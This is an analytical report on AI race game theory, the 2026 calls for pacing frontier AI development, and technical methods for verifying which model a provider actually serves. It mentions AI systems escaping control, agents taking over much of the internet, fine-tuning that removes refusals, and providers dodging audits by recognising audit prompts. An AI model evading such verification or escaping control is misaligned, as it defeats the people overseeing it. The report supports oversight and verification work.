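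Permanent restraint is worth R + δR + δ²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). A developer that cheats until it is caught gets a total of C, where

C = T + δ[qP/(1 − δ) + (1 − q)C]

The cheat gets T now. In the next round, it either faces a permanent race or, if nobody has noticed, is back where it started. Restraint holds if R/(1 − δ) is at least as large as C, which rearranges to

q ≥ (1 − δ)(T − R) / (δ(R − P))

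With δ = 0.9, the required chance of detection is about 0.11 per round. With δ = 0.5, it is 1, so every cheat must be caught immediately, and with any lower δ even certain detection is not enough. δ also includes the chance that there will be another round. If it includes nothing else, δ = 0.9 means the race lasts ten rounds on average, and δ = 0.5 means it lasts two. Modest inspections could therefore support an agreement between developers who expect years of competition, but not between those who think the race is nearly over.

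The formula assumes that a developer can still respond effectively after it catches a rival cheating. This assumption fails if cheating gives the rival a decisive lead, one so large that returning to racing makes no difference. Suppose each round of cheating has a 10% chance of producing such a lead before anyone can react, and the cheater then gets a payoff of 5 in every later round. With δ = 0.9, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating rises from 0.11 to 0.23. If the chance of a decisive lead is 30%, the required chance of detection is 0.59, and above about 44%, even certain detection would not deter cheating.

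If honest developers have a 5% chance per round of appearing to cheat, false alarms end the agreement after only 20 rounds on average. Developers also have less to lose by cheating on an agreement that may soon collapse anyway, so the required chance of detection rises to 0.21. Responding to an alarm with a temporary race instead of a permanent one would let the agreement survive mistakes, but it would also weaken the threat. With a three-round punishment and no false alarms, the chance of detection would have to reach 0.41.

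### What rivals know about each other

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016), the best-known model of an AI race, leaves out detection and punishment. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1 and cannot revise it. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with a probability of one minus the winner's safety level. If there is a disaster, every team gets 0. Otherwise the winner gets 1 and each other team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams.

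*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains that each team has an incentive to cut safety to improve its chances of winning, which encourages the others to do the same. When the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety level is only Δ/e (or 1, if that is lower), where Δ is its lead over the second team and e is the level of enmity between teams. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would prefer to cut its own safety and win. With full enmity (e = 1) and a lead of 0.3, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the risk of disaster is 70%. Halving the enmity reduces the risk to 40%.

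If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity is at its maximum, the average risk is 67% with two teams. It is 83% with five, because the top two are usually closer in capability. Armstrong and colleagues also found that information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. The risk is 50% for two teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, because neither knows exactly how much safety it must give up to win.

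This seems to conflict with the detection formula, in which information helps. The results differ because teams in the 2016 model choose only once, so they can use what they learn to undercut a rival but not to punish one. The kind of information may also matter, since proof that a rival is keeping its promise supports restraint, while news that the rival is only slightly behind may weaken it.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model a race in which two firms can change speed at any time. A safety threshold, such as the state of research on controlling AI, advances at a fixed speed. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of it, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits. Which outcomes are stable depends on the effective hazard, a measure of how much risk racing adds. In one of their examples, safety advances at half the firms' top speed,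 and the results are as follows:

| Effective hazard | What happens |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Each firm earns more when both race than when both keep pace with safety, so they race |
| 0.5 to 1 | Both prefer to keep pace, but racing is also stable |
| Above 1 | A race is unstable, because the leader gains by slowing down even if its rival does not |

The middle range is an assurance game. At a hazard of 0.9, two level firms each get 0.40 if they keep pace together and about 0.345 if they race. A firm with a small lead gets 0.340 if it slows down alone and resumes racing when its rival catches up, so trying this leaves it slightly worse off.

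In the lowest range, the firms do not want an agreement, so verification would be useless. Racing could still be bad for everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' lost profits as the cost of a disaster, and they note that firms that also cared about society's losses would be more willing to slow down.

They then assume that each firm sees its rival's progress only after a delay, when a model goes from internal use to public release. In most of the middle range, pacing holds only if this delay is below a certain limit. If the delay is longer, a firm that cheats can build too large a lead before anyone reacts, so firms are again tempted to cheat, as in the prisoner's dilemma. AISI has warned that companies use their strongest models internally for months before release, and this practice is therefore a problem for coordination as well as for testing.

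Trust matters as well as speed. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) presents a related model in which a firm that stops cannot start again, and each firm may suspect its rival is a "crazy type" that will never stop. When trust is already high, the chance that two rational firms race forever shrinks with the square of the remaining doubt, so halving the doubt cuts that chance to about a quarter of its previous value.

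### How much restraint by one company achieves

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much competition speeds up AI companies. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing companies take 18 months to get through this period, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule on how much computing each may use for research, they would take 69 months, with a 4.1% chance of catastrophe.

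The companies race because they compete for a commercial prize and because each bears only part of the risk that its own speed adds. The prize matters more. When Gan removes it before the other cause, over 90% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule disappears. Averaged over both orders of removal, the prize accounts for 65% of the difference. Restraint by one company achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only partly. Requiring every company to devote 25% of its computing to safety, with no limit on speed, reduces the risk only to 53.6%.

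Gan presents these figures as a scenario rather than a forecast. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing companies spend half their computing on research, then chose the strength of competition that would produce that split. No strength of competition produces it if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%. The finding that one company achieves little alone is more believable than the exact numbers, because it requires only that rivals not fully match the company's restraint.

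In Gan's model, if every company published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace they would set if they coordinated. But real companies publish late and keep some work private, and foreign rivals would read the findings too.

### How people behave in a race

In most of these models, developers calculate perfectly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave. They paired participants and had them repeatedly choose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. Each unsafe choice raised the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further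 round.

Players chose the unsafe option about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, contrary to the researchers' prediction. Players' attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either. Their opponents' choices mattered more. In an analysis of 338 participants, an unsafe choice by the opponent raised the odds of an unsafe choice in the next round by roughly 80%. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than players who were ahead, although the evidence for this is weaker.

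The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions failed, so the patterns still need to be confirmed in another experiment. The risk in the experiment also fell only on whoever took it, whereas an AI disaster could harm both sides. Still, the results suggest that a warning about danger may do less to slow a developer than evidence that its rival has slowed.

### Thresholds that nobody can locate

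Shared danger can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, but only if people know roughly where the danger begins. Barrett and Dannenberg demonstrated this in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012). They put participants in groups of ten and gave each person 20 chips, ten worth €0.10 and ten worth €1, along with a separate €20. Every chip contributed paid each member €0.05. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15.

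A player who contributes 15 chips gives up €6. If everyone else contributes 15, withholding a single €1 chip triggers the €15 loss, so each player does better by cooperating. Groups that knew the threshold almost always avoided the loss. They cooperated about as well when they knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20.

Cooperation collapsed when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips. Within that range, each additional €1 chip lowered the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which was worth €0.15 to the player who gave it, on top of the usual €0.05. Players were therefore back in a prisoner's dilemma, because giving a chip cost them €1 and returned only €0.20 to them, even though it was worth €2 to the group.

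In a 2014 follow-up, Barrett and Dannenberg varied the width of the range and found that behaviour changed sharply at a certain width. With the payoffs above, the last chip is worth its cost to the player only if the range is narrower than about 16 chips. Better science that only narrowed the range from 100 chips to 50 would not help.

Mengesha argues that coordination on AI safety is weak because developers disagree about where unacceptable risk begins and cannot see how others would respond. Nobody knows which level of capability would make an AI system uncontrollable, and the plausible range is wide. An agreed limit, such as one on pretraining loss, would give developers a definite line. But crossing it would not automatically cause a disaster, so other developers or governments would have to detect violations and penalize them.

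### The calls for pacing in 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter that describes the race in similar terms. According to the letter, every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and the world lacks the tools to slow everyone together. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. Those who signed included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

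The letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed it because it helps establish common knowledge, meaning that people know about a problem and know that others know. Common knowledge is valuable in an assurance game. Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the idea, while Meta declined to comment.

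In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further and called for slower progress, for two reasons. The first was recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable successors, which had sped up development since about the summer. The second was the Hugging Face attack. Amodei worried that a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. Amodei argued that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

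The essay has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including China.

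The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* reports that, for the third step, Amodei ranked possible agreements by difficulty. The easiest would ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Next would come testing before release, then a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and finally a substantial limit on all AI progress. Amodei compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other. In the repeated game, such a limit would reduce the risk without either country giving up much if the other cheated.

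Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day and promised to admit independent evaluators too. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. The replies fit an assurance game, but developers in a prisoner's dilemma would also give up little by making them.

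### Why governments resisted

President Trump rejected a slowdown. Alberto, who writes about AI in the newsletter *The Algorithmic Bridge*, quotes Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI wins." Detection does least to sustain restraint when a lead would be decisive in this way. If a government believes that the first country to build much stronger AI will dominate permanently, it has little reason to value a threat to resume racing later.

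Alberto also quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. The objection has some basis in the plan. According to The Indian Express, Amodei wants to keep restricting exports of advanced chips to China, act against smuggling and model theft, and widen the American lead over three to five years to create room for negotiation. He also says American companies should not slow down alone if Chinese ones can keep advancing.

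A large lead could give the United States time to be careful, as in *Racing to the Precipice*. But an agreement that preserves the lead offers China less than joint restraint between equals, while continued racing offers it some chance of catching up. In the repeated game, such an agreement lowers China's payoff from mutual restraint (R), so a higher chance of detection is needed to keep it from cheating. China may accept narrow agreements on biological weapons more readily, since they would not lock it into its position in the race.

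Competition between states can also make restraint harder to discuss. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would encourage secrecy and make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research. Officials might also accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed worse. They would then no longer be in an assurance game, because they would prefer to race despite the risk of disaster.

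### The waiting period and Anthropic's own delays

On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, mandatory testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and safety requirements that developers must meet before going beyond certain capabilities. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that the speed limit could require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

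Such a wait matters most if AI development becomes very fast. If each new model could build its successor in 30 days, a company could produce about 12 generations a year without a wait, about four with a 60-day wait, and about three with a 90-day wait. The real effect would be smaller, because people and older models could keep working on the successor during the wait.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, which would still allow about eight generations a year in this example. The difference between 14 days and 60 to 90 gives some idea of how much more restraint Amodei would accept if rivals had to do the same. Anthropic also delayed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei says this let the company move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues.

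According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei called six weeks substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. They are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay could use up half of a three-month lead over an American rival, but only an eighth to a quarter of the lead over China. This is a good reason to try to coordinate American companies first, even though politicians talk more about China.

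Outsiders cannot easily confirm Anthropic's sacrifice. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, notes that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule, and that Anthropic decides when its safety work is good enough. Anthropic also exempts safety and security research from the 14-day wait and decides for itself what counts. It had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October filing for its stock market listing. The post accepts that something was probably delayed, since a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk. But a rival deciding whether to slow down too would want better evidence.

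### Too weak, or too risky

Some critics want much stricter limits on AI development. Common Dreams reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently and pause other advanced development until there are comprehensive federal rules. Andrew Yoon of the safety organisation CivAI thinks Amodei's waiting periods are too short to prevent a dramatic acceleration. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that regulators cannot yet reliably tell which models will be dangerous, so case-by-case approval could give official backing to reckless development.

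Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI agrees with much of the November essay but doubts that Anthropic will act on it. The only federal bill the company had promoted, a draft from October, would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Lobbying is better evidence of a company's preferences than an essay, because it affects the rules the company will have to follow. Amodei has promised to make legislation on the five principles a top priority, so Anthropic's position on the next strong bill will be a useful test of that promise.

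Amodei opposes a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. thezvi asks whether Amodei would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. If so, the main obstacle is assurance that the other parties would comply, and better verification could change Amodei's position. If not, Amodei thinks the benefits of continued progress outweigh the remaining risk, and verification would not resolve that disagreement.

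Other critics think even pacing may go too far. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are unsure whether pacing would do more good than harm, but they recommend preparing for it by developing verification technology and deciding which levels of automated research would be dangerous. If AI reached one of those levels, companies would get incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work and wider use of existing models. Restraint would then cost companies less, because they could keep earning money from those models.

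### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Some companies' safety policies already make restraint conditional on what others do. Mengesha notes that Anthropic's policy allowed it to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without comparable ones. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework has a similar clause that applies if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

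The argument for these clauses is that a careful company should not lose influence to a careless one for little benefit. If criminals can already use a rival's unprotected model, filters on a second, equally capable model may prevent few attacks. The argument is less convincing for accidents. If two systems each have an independent 10% chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one does is 19%, so the second system nearly doubles the risk.

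The clauses resemble the threat in the repeated game, but they are a poor deterrent. A company that removes its safeguards in response to a rival may spare that rival a competitive disadvantage instead of punishing it. The companies also judge for themselves when the conditions are met, and mistakes could spread. Suppose five companies have such clauses, and each has a 2% chance per quarter of wrongly concluding that a rival has dropped its safeguards. The chance that at least one makes this mistake within two years is about 55%. If that company then lowers its own safeguards, the others could have a real reason to lower theirs.

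A clause could also work in the other direction, committing companies to add restraint if others do. In June, Tech Trenches said that Anthropic's first slowdown pledge, which applied only if every rival did the same, "never has to be kept". A single holdout would release everyone. A pledge that took effect once, say, the three leading developers had joined would be easier to trigger, although those three would have to accept some risk that a fourth would catch up.

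### The antitrust problem

Antitrust law may prevent even companies that trust each other from agreeing on restraint. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The law firm Holland & Knight explains that courts treat some agreements between competitors as illegal per se, without considering whether they had good effects. These include agreements whose only purpose is to limit output. A promise by several developers to slow down together could be one of these, and a safety justification would then be unlikely to make it legal.

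Courts judge other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. The wording and structure of an agreement can determine which test applies. Companies that jointly fund safety research but separately decide when to release their models are in a much stronger legal position than companies that agree on a release date. But the legally safer agreement lacks the limit on speed that would end the race.

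Existing antitrust exemptions give only partial protection. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act ensures that courts apply the rule of reason to joint research ventures and can limit those ventures' damages, but it was not written for agreements to do less research. In September, Amodei therefore suggested government mediation or antitrust waivers. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before addressing safety, which is true of measures a company can take alone, such as admitting evaluators.

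Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected that a waiver would let a few powerful companies in one country write the rules for everyone. A cartel and a safety agreement can look the same from outside because both restrict what customers can buy and may protect leading companies from newcomers. Limiting the waiver to specific safety measures, having a government agency present and publishing the terms would reduce this danger but not remove it.

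Legislation would avoid much of the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a mandatory waiting period are not making an agreement with one another. American law generally allows competitors to lobby together for such a rule, but it gives them much less protection if they jointly restrict output to pressure the government. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Supreme Court ruled against lawyers who had jointly refused work until the city government raised their pay, even though they were seeking a change in the law. Developers could therefore ask Congress together for a 60-day wait, but they would take a serious legal risk if they agreed to begin one before Congress acted.

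## Checking which model a provider is running

Promises of restraint are more useful if outsiders can check what a company says about its models. A company's claim that it serves the model that was tested is one of the easier claims to check, because it concerns weights and arithmetic, not intentions. The claim can also be false by accident. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) describes a bug in Anthropic's service that went unnoticed for weeks. It kept the model from choosing the most likely next words, so some people who wrote in English got answers containing Thai or Chinese characters.

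A provider, meaning any company that runs a model for customers, can also save money by substituting a smaller model without telling them, or by quantising the original, which means storing each weight with fewer bits. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight but 35 at 4 bits. The quantised model usually gives similar answers, but it is not the model the testers examined.

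There are four main ways to check, and each needs a different kind of access and trust.

| Method | What the checker needs | What the checker must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Output tests | A customer account, and sample answers from the right model | That the samples are genuine, and that the provider treats the checker like other customers |
| Recomputation | Records of requests and answers, and a copy of the weights | That the records are complete and the copy is the tested model |
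| Attestation | A signed statement from the provider's chips | The chip manufacturers, and whoever reviewed the software |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | A mathematical proof for each answer checked | The proof method and the code that implements it |

### Comparing answers

Language models choose their words partly at random, so two sets of answers from the same model will differ. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, dealt with this by using a two-sample test, a statistical method for judging whether two sets of data come from the same source. The checker sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then measures how similar the answers are by counting the positions where two answers have the same token. The distance between the two sources is

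distance = a + b − 2c

where a is the average similarity between two answers from the trusted copy, b is the average between two answers from the service, and c is the average between one answer from each. If both sources run the same model, the distance should be close to zero. If answers match in 12 positions on average within each source but only 9 across sources, the distance is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6.

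To test whether a distance of 6 could be due to chance, the checker pools all the answers, splits them at random into two groups and calculates the distance again. The checker does this 1,000 times and concludes that the models differ if fewer than 5% of the random splits give a distance of 6 or more.

With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for changes such as quantisation. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after one short round of training, even when the training data was code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. This is useful for safety because fine-tuning can undo a model's refusals.

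Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered four of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven of the services gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta had published. The largest model tested had 70 billion parameters, and each audit cost less than $1. One company's version of a small Llama model differed from the original about as much as a different model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, did. The test could not show why the answers differed, so some of the differences may have come from software mistakes or unusual settings.

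A provider that wants to avoid detection has a good chance of doing so. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained text classifiers to distinguish original models from quantised versions, and the classifiers were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. The two-sample test did better on some large models, but when only 20% of the answers came from a quantised model, its detection rate fell to about 5%, the same as its false alarm rate. Providers can also recognise well-known benchmark questions and answer those with the advertised model.

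More recent tests are better at recognising a different model, but they still mistake some other changes for a substitution. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes a test that flagged 78% of substituted models and only 8% of small changes to temperature, the setting for how randomly a model picks its words. But it also flagged 61% of cases where the right model was running at a different level of reasoning effort. A checker might want to know about that change too, since more reasoning can make the same weights more capable.

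For closed models, the harder problem is finding something to compare the answers with. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) covers 16 models and takes each one's fingerprints from a reference service. This can expose a dishonest reseller, but not a dishonest developer whose own service is the reference. Testers who examine a model before release could partly solve this by keeping a few thousand of its answers and later comparing them with what customers receive. They would have to keep their prompts secret and hope that the provider does not recognise them.

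### Running the calculation again

A checker with a copy of the weights can repeat the provider's work. The provider records every request and answer and publishes a hash of the records, a short string that changes if anyone alters the data. The checker picks a random sample, confirms that those records fit the hash, runs the same requests through its own copy, and compares the answers. The checker must choose the sample after the provider publishes the hash, because otherwise a dishonest provider could keep adjusting its records until the sample missed the false ones.

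Even an honest provider's answers will not always match the checker's, because computers round numbers. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds 4 and 4 first, it gets 8, then rounds 1,008 to 1,010. AI chips add long lists of numbers, in an order that depends on the chip, the software and how many other customers' requests the chip is processing. *Hawkeye* (2026) also notes that Nvidia does not specify details such as how its chips round, so the same model with the same input and random seed can give different answers on different chips.

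The differences are tiny, but they can change which token is most likely, and every later token depends on that choice. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model with 235 billion parameters, set to always pick the most likely token, gave 80 different answers when it was run 1,000 times on the same prompt.

Their own method, Token-DiFR, stops such differences from accumulating. The checker does not generate a new answer. It feeds the provider's answer into the model and works out, at each position, which token it would have chosen after the provider's earlier tokens. It also uses the same random seed. In the sampling procedure they studied, the software gives each possible token a score, adds random noise that depends on the seed, and picks the highest total. The checker's measure is

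gap = (total for the checker's choice) − (total for the provider's choice)

The gap is zero when the two agree, which happens for more than 98% of tokens. A gap of 0.02 could easily come from rounding, while many gaps of 2 or 3 would suggest a different model.

To set the tolerance, the researchers ran the correct model on several types of chip and measured the gaps that honest providers would produce, then looked for larger ones. Token-DiFR could almost perfectly distinguish a model quantised to 4 bits from the correct one after 300 tokens, roughly a long paragraph. Detecting a subtler change, which compresses the data the model stores about the text so far, took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

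The tolerance depends on which differences the checker is prepared to accept. For the largest model the researchers tried, with 30 billion parameters, one widely used software package produced gaps as large as those from the compressed notes, even when the provider was honest. They left that package out to keep the tolerance from becoming too loose. Even then, their standard measure could not reliably detect a small change in temperature when they pooled results from two types of chip, though it could when the checker and provider used the same type.

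Recomputation requires almost nothing from the provider except storage. Checking also takes less computing time than the original run, since a model can process a finished answer three to five times as fast as it can write one. The main limit is that the checker needs the weights. A frontier developer will not give them to an outsider, so the checker would probably have to work on a secure machine at the developer's site, and would then need to trust that machine.

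### Fingerprints and exact repetition

Checkers can also compare activations, the intermediate numbers a model calculates to produce each token. Activations reveal more than tokens do, because two models can produce the same token from different activations. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) found in *TOPLOC* that rounding affects large activations less than small ones. Their method therefore keeps only the 128 largest from the model's last layer, once every 32 tokens, and packs them into 258 bytes. Storing the full activations would take about 1,000 times as much space. In tests on three small models, the method detected every change of model, prompt or precision and raised no false alarms. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes the method's use in a real training run, in which strangers contributed computing power and lost rewards if their work failed a random check.

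Karvonen and colleagues found that TOPLOC's single tolerance for all models was too loose to catch quantisation, and that their own fingerprint could detect 4-bit quantisation from two tokens. They also point out that a match on any such fingerprint shows only that the right model processed the text, not that it wrote it. A provider could produce an answer by other means and then run it through the right model to get a valid fingerprint. There would be no point in doing this to save money, because the provider would still have to run the expensive model, but a provider with another reason to hide what it was doing might do it anyway.

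Another approach is to remove the differences between runs so that no tolerance is needed. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a commercial system in which even a one-bit difference between independent reruns counts as a dispute. *Vosti* (2026) explains why exact agreement is hard in an ordinary service. The software constantly regroups customers' requests and reuses or discards earlier results, each of which can change the order of the arithmetic. Exact repetition is easiest when both sides use the same chips and software, so a developer that sells one model through several cloud companies might need a separate exact version for each.

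### How many answers to check

Nobody needs to rerun every answer. If a share f of the answers is wrong and the checker examines n answers at random, the chance of finding at least one wrong answer is

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 0.1% of answers are wrong, 3,000 checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one. That chance is almost the same whether the service gives a million answers a day or a billion. For a service that gives ten million a day, 3,000 checks would mean rerunning 0.03% of the work.

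The formula assumes that each check gives a clear result. If the tolerance wrongly flags 1% of honest answers, a checker running 3,000 checks would expect about 30 false alarms and only three wrong answers, and could not tell them apart. A stricter standard of proof reduces false alarms but misses more wrong answers.

In *IMMACULATE*, Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026) accept a low detection rate for each answer and compensate by checking many answers. They estimate that their method wrongly flags fewer than one honest answer in 100,000. On LLaMA3-70B, it caught 42% to 99% of answers from a much smaller substitute, depending on the type of question, but only 5% to 10% of answers from a quantised version. If a provider cheats on 10% of requests and the method catches 1% of those, each check has a 0.1% chance of exposing the provider, and 3,000 checks give a 95% chance of at least one detection.

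In one scheme, the checker poses as an ordinary customer and reveals its identity only after it has the answer. The provider must then show how far the scores behind that answer were from those of a full-precision model whose hash it published earlier. It does this on secure hardware, so the checker never sees the weights. Keeping the necessary records slowed LLaMA3-70B by 0.3%. Each audited answer took about 400 times as long to verify as to generate, but if the checker audits one request in 100,000, verification adds about 0.4% to the total computing time.

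Guo and colleagues assume that the provider cheats to save money and so must cheat often. But some of the cases that matter most for safety would be rare. For example, a company might give one favoured customer a version without safeguards. If that customer's requests were one in a million, it would take about three million random checks to have a 95% chance of finding one. Random sampling is therefore good evidence of what most customers receive, but it can easily miss exceptions.

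### Attestation by secure hardware

Secure hardware can cover every request a machine handles. It encrypts a program and its data while they are in use, so even the machine's operator cannot read or change them. When the machine starts, the hardware takes a hash of the loaded software and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. A customer or inspector compares the hash with the expected one before sending anything. To link the signed hash to a particular model, the approved software must also check the hash of the weights as it loads them. Cai and colleagues note that outsiders must then be able to inspect the software, since a signature on an unknown program proves very little.

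The protection now causes a fairly small loss of output. Cai and colleagues measured a loss of less than 3% in total output for a small model on a busy Nvidia H100 chip. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports losses of 4% to 8% on the same type of chip. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, tested newer chips for the vendor Confidential.ai and found losses of about 1% to 3% with good settings. With standard software, the loss could reach 30% to 40%. Nearly all of the loss comes from encrypting traffic to and between chips, because the calculations themselves run at normal speed. Their largest model, with 397 billion parameters, lost 11% with short inputs and 2% with long ones.

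Asad and Grunseid measured the overhead of the protection but did not examine whether it can be defeated. People with physical access to the machines have defeated some secure hardware. Physical attacks matter more here than in the usual commercial setting, where a customer wants protection from a cloud company that has little reason to attack its own machines. A developer that breaks an agreement may own the building and have months to attack the chips.

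The other main limit is coverage. Guo and colleagues note that only certain Nvidia chips offer this protection, and that Google, Amazon and Huawei would have to redesign their AI systems at considerable cost to offer it. An inspector could get signed statements from a company's Nvidia machines and learn nothing about its other machines.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a provider did a calculation correctly without revealing the weights or requiring anyone to trust the provider's hardware. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights, which works like a hash, and turns the model's calculations into a long list of equations. It then produces a proof that the published answer satisfies those equations for the committed weights.

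A verifier can check a calculation without repeating it. Take matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the work in a language model. Multiplying two square matrices with 10,000 rows takes about a trillion multiplications by the ordinary method. To check the result, the verifier picks a random column of numbers, multiplies it by the claimed result, and compares the answer with what comes from multiplying the same column by the two original matrices in turn. This takes about 300 million multiplications, and a wrong result is very unlikely to pass. Proof systems use more elaborate versions of this idea that also hide the weights.

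Proofs are quick to check but slow to produce. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an early system, zkLLM, on a model with 7 billion parameters and found that producing a proof took 388 seconds and checking it took 2.4 seconds. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports that proving a single pass of a model with 13 billion parameters takes close to 15 minutes. *zkComposer* (2026) reports that another system, zkGPT, needed 147.7 seconds to prove 64 tokens, about 1,500 times as long as the same machine took to generate them.

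Proof times are falling quickly. *Sable* (2026) compares systems by the time they need per parameter and per token. At zkLLM's rate, proving 1,000 tokens from a model with 32 billion parameters would take about 16 minutes. At Sable's, it would take 15 to 24 seconds, although part of the gain comes from a faster chip and Sable does not yet hide the weights. FlashProve does hide them, and it works at a rate similar to Sable's on a much larger model that uses only some of its weights for each token. If that rate held for a model with 400 billion active parameters, which nobody has yet shown, proving 1,000 tokens would take nearly four minutes. That is far too slow for every answer, but eight machines could prove a sample of 3,000 such answers in about a day.

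A provider can handle a large model now by proving only parts of each calculation. In *Seal, Then Sample*, Lim and Yong (2026) divided a run of Llama-2-70B into 163 pieces, committed to the numbers passing between them, and proved the first piece, the last piece and three others chosen at random. This took 21 minutes, and checking the proof took 46 seconds without access to the weights. If one of the 161 pieces between the first and last was false, the chance of catching it was only 3 in 161, or about 1.9%. Reaching 95% would take 160 independent audits of the same fault. Their prototype does not guarantee that the weights stay secret.

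Most of these systems verify a slightly different version of the model, because they need whole-number arithmetic and ordinary AI chips use rounded decimals. On a small model, Lim and Yong's whole-number version gave the same most likely next token as the original only 85% of the time. A valid proof would therefore give little assurance that safety test results apply to the model being run, unless the testers had examined the whole-number version.

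### What a match leaves open

A perfect match between the served weights and the tested ones does not verify the safeguards around them. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share their weights, so a hash of the weights could not show which of the two a customer was using. It also could not show whether the provider's filters were on or what hidden instructions the model received. Attestation can also cover the filters and instructions, but then somebody would have to approve the new software every time the company adjusted a filter.

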